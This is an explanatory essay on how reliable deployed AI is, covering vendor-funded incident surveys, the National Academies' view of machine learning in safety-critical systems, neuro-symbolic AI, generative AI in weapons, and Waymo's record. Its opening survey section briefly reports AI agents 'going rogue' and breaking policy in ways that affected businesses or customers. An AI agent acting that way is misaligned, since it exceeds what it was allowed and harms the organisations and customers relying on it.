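Surveys do not depend on news coverage, but companies that sell AI products or related services paid for most of the recent ones. Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026) describes a survey that the British standards body BSI commissioned in August 2026. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* and TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* cover two other surveys. Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026) presents the company's own survey.

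| Who paid, and what they sell | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| BSI: certification and training in AI management | 1,287 managers and executives in nine countries | 75% had an AI failure in the past year |
| IBM: AI technology and consulting | 3,221 executives at large organisations in eight countries | 80% had an AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders |
| Dataiku: software for building and managing AI | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | 31% had seen an agent break a policy and affect the business or a customer |
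| Paligo: systems that manage the information AI uses | 411 business leaders in Europe and the US | 70% had a materially wrong AI answer or action at least monthly |

These results depend heavily on wording. BSI's definition of failure includes hallucinations, wrong information given to customers, unsuitable chatbot replies and agents that do not work as intended. A company with one bad chatbot reply therefore counts the same as one where somebody was hurt. Of the companies that reported failures, 28% said safety was affected, which is about 21% of the whole sample. That figure does not show how many people, if any, were injured.

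Large organisations are also more likely to have at least one incident because they use more systems. If each system has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an organisation with n systems has at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each system independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 23% for an organisation with five systems and 79% for one with 30. IBM surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which may run many systems, so its 80% figure could reflect many fairly reliable systems or a few unreliable ones.

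Paligo announced that 49% of respondents reported consequences for safety, compliance or reputation. This headline figure can exaggerate the share because it adds the percentages for the three answers (17%, 17% and 15%), which counts anyone who chose more than one of them more than once. Paligo also stated that at least 19% reported one of the three, so the true share is between 19% and 49%.

Managers may not know about every failure either. Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化。日本では45%がAI導入で、若手・新入社員向けの雇用機会が減少と回答* (2026) reports that 42% of the leaders in BSI's survey used AI tools their organisation had not approved. ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* adds that 51% often used AI without considering whether it was the best option. About 65% said they properly applied a standards-based policy for safe AI use, but only 38% had an AI governance programme and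 47% a process for managing incidents. This mismatch may mean that some leaders were overconfident or understood the questions differently.

### The National Academies committee's conclusions

The National Academies committee thinks that machine learning alone cannot reach the failure rates required of safety-critical systems. It still accepts machine learning in these systems, but wants engineers to make each system safer than its learned parts. For example, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can help when a camera fails, and a component can trigger a fallback when its uncertainty about an input is high.

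Backups help less when the same conditions defeat both parts. Suppose each of two sensors fails with probability p, and a share β of failures affects both at once. A standard approximation for the chance that both fail is

p² + βp

If two sensors each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. If 1% of each sensor's failures are shared with the other, both fail together about 11 times in a million. Heavy rain could cause a shared failure by impairing cameras and lidar at the same time.

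Waymo's record suggests that good system design can nevertheless make a system far more reliable than an image classifier's error rate would imply. Its three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles amount to one in about 3.6 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. That is within a factor of three of aviation's overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. The comparison is rough, because three crashes are very few and an air accident can kill hundreds of people.

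The National Academies research plan includes test data divided into scenarios, each with an estimate of the potential harm. Developers would train a component to keep its risk below a set limit even if the mix of scenarios changed. This would address rare but dangerous cases that an average hides, provided somebody had thought of the scenario. The committee accepts that detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on a similar assumption, which nobody can check before deployment. The plan proposes future research based on knowledge at the end of 2024 and has no safety record.

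### Would rule-based AI be more reliable?

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with human-written rules and logic. He argues that rule-based programs can guarantee correct answers within a narrow field, while neural networks handle more varied tasks without such guarantees.

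His clearest evidence comes from tests at Arizona State University, in which programs planned how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, solved 97.8% of the standard problems. It solved only 52.8% and 37.3% of the problems in two altered versions, and 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a rule-based planner, solved all of them and cost much less to run.

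Block stacking suits such a planner because people can write down every rule and the position of every block, but nobody can describe a busy junction or a sick patient that completely. Carchidi acknowledges that rule-based systems fail outside the knowledge people give them. In 1984, critics of a US military computing programme likewise warned that its systems would act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated.

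Carchidi also cites tests in which changing the single character that separates the examples in a prompt changed GPT-4o's score by up to 45.6 percentage points. Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and GPT-5 has executed more than 2,100 simple steps in a row. His broader point has held up better, since reliability rose far less than accuracy in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

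Carchidi cites no neuro-symbolic system with a better safety record in deployment, and he calls the approach a long shot that deserves funding as a hedge. Combining rules with learning can create new failures, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Rules are more promising as hard limits, such as a ban on freeway driving or an access token that doesn't permit deleting data.

He rejects simply isolating learned components, arguing that a component adds little if its output is not critical. The Swedish breast-screening trial is a counterexample, because the software saved a great deal of work even though a radiologist still read every examination.

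### Generative AI in weapons

In a 2025 position paper that Carchidi summarises, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, proposes banning generative AI from influencing the control, activation, supervision, direction or governance of any weapon. She argues that it makes too many errors, may respond differently to the same input and cannot reason well enough under uncertainty. She adds that drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development, while generative AI had none. Companies therefore skipped the stage at which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions.

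Repeated tests of agents support her point about inconsistency. Opponents in war also have a reason to search for weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did, and nobody can undo a mistaken strike. However, her point about skipped testing supports waiting until the tests are complete, not a permanent ban.

Older automation can also be unsafe. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which used conventional software, shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. To show that a ban would reduce mistaken strikes, researchers would need to compare generative AI with the people and software that would replace it. Militaries publish little of the data needed for this comparison.

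### Does the product work at all?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people debating AI policy too often assume that deployed AI works. They may debate whether a hiring tool is fair, for example, without asking whether it can identify good employees. The paper describes products that are meant to do impossible tasks, contain engineering mistakes, break down after release or fall short of what the seller claimed.

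Epic's first sepsis model and New York City's chatbot both fit this argument, because organisations put them into use before anyone outside had shown that they worked. But a collection of failures cannot show what share of products fail, and the cooling controllers and the Swedish screening software did work. The evidence therefore supports asking for proof that each product works, not assuming that most are useless. This remedy has a reasonable record in medicine, where independent tests exposed the weakness of Epic's first model and later showed that the second was better.

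### The case for going ahead

Carchidi also disputes the expectation that ordinary progress in machine learning will solve the problem. Better models have helped with some tasks, such as predicting sepsis and citing real sources, but have not made agents consistent. Narrowing the operating domain works only when the operator can tell where the domain ends, and Waymo could not do this reliably for closed lanes.

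Monitoring works only if someone can respond in time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street at dead traffic lights, and the sudden demand for help appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff. Staffing that is ample on a normal day can be too low when every car needs help at once. Ordinary companies may be even less prepared. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could* describes a survey by ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certification. Of the British respondents, 59% did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a crisis, and only 21% were confident of doing so within 30 minutes.

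Refusing to use AI can also lead to more deaths if the AI would be safer than what people use now. Kalra and Groves (2017) made this argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing the cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

The size of the benefit depends on a difference in death rates that is hard to measure. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 billion miles of human driving cause about 1,200 deaths. If the rate for driverless cars were 20% lower or higher, there would be 240 fewer or more deaths over the same distance. The argument is therefore strong for Waymo's city service, whose serious crash rate is far below the human benchmark, though its effect on deaths is still uncertain. It is much weaker for systems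 that nobody has compared with the people they would replace.

Cummings objects that testing self-driving cars on public roads makes the public bear the risk of developing them. Companies can reduce that risk by testing with trained drivers and expanding to new roads only after the cars have done well on the old ones. Pedestrians and other drivers still take part in these tests without agreeing to them.
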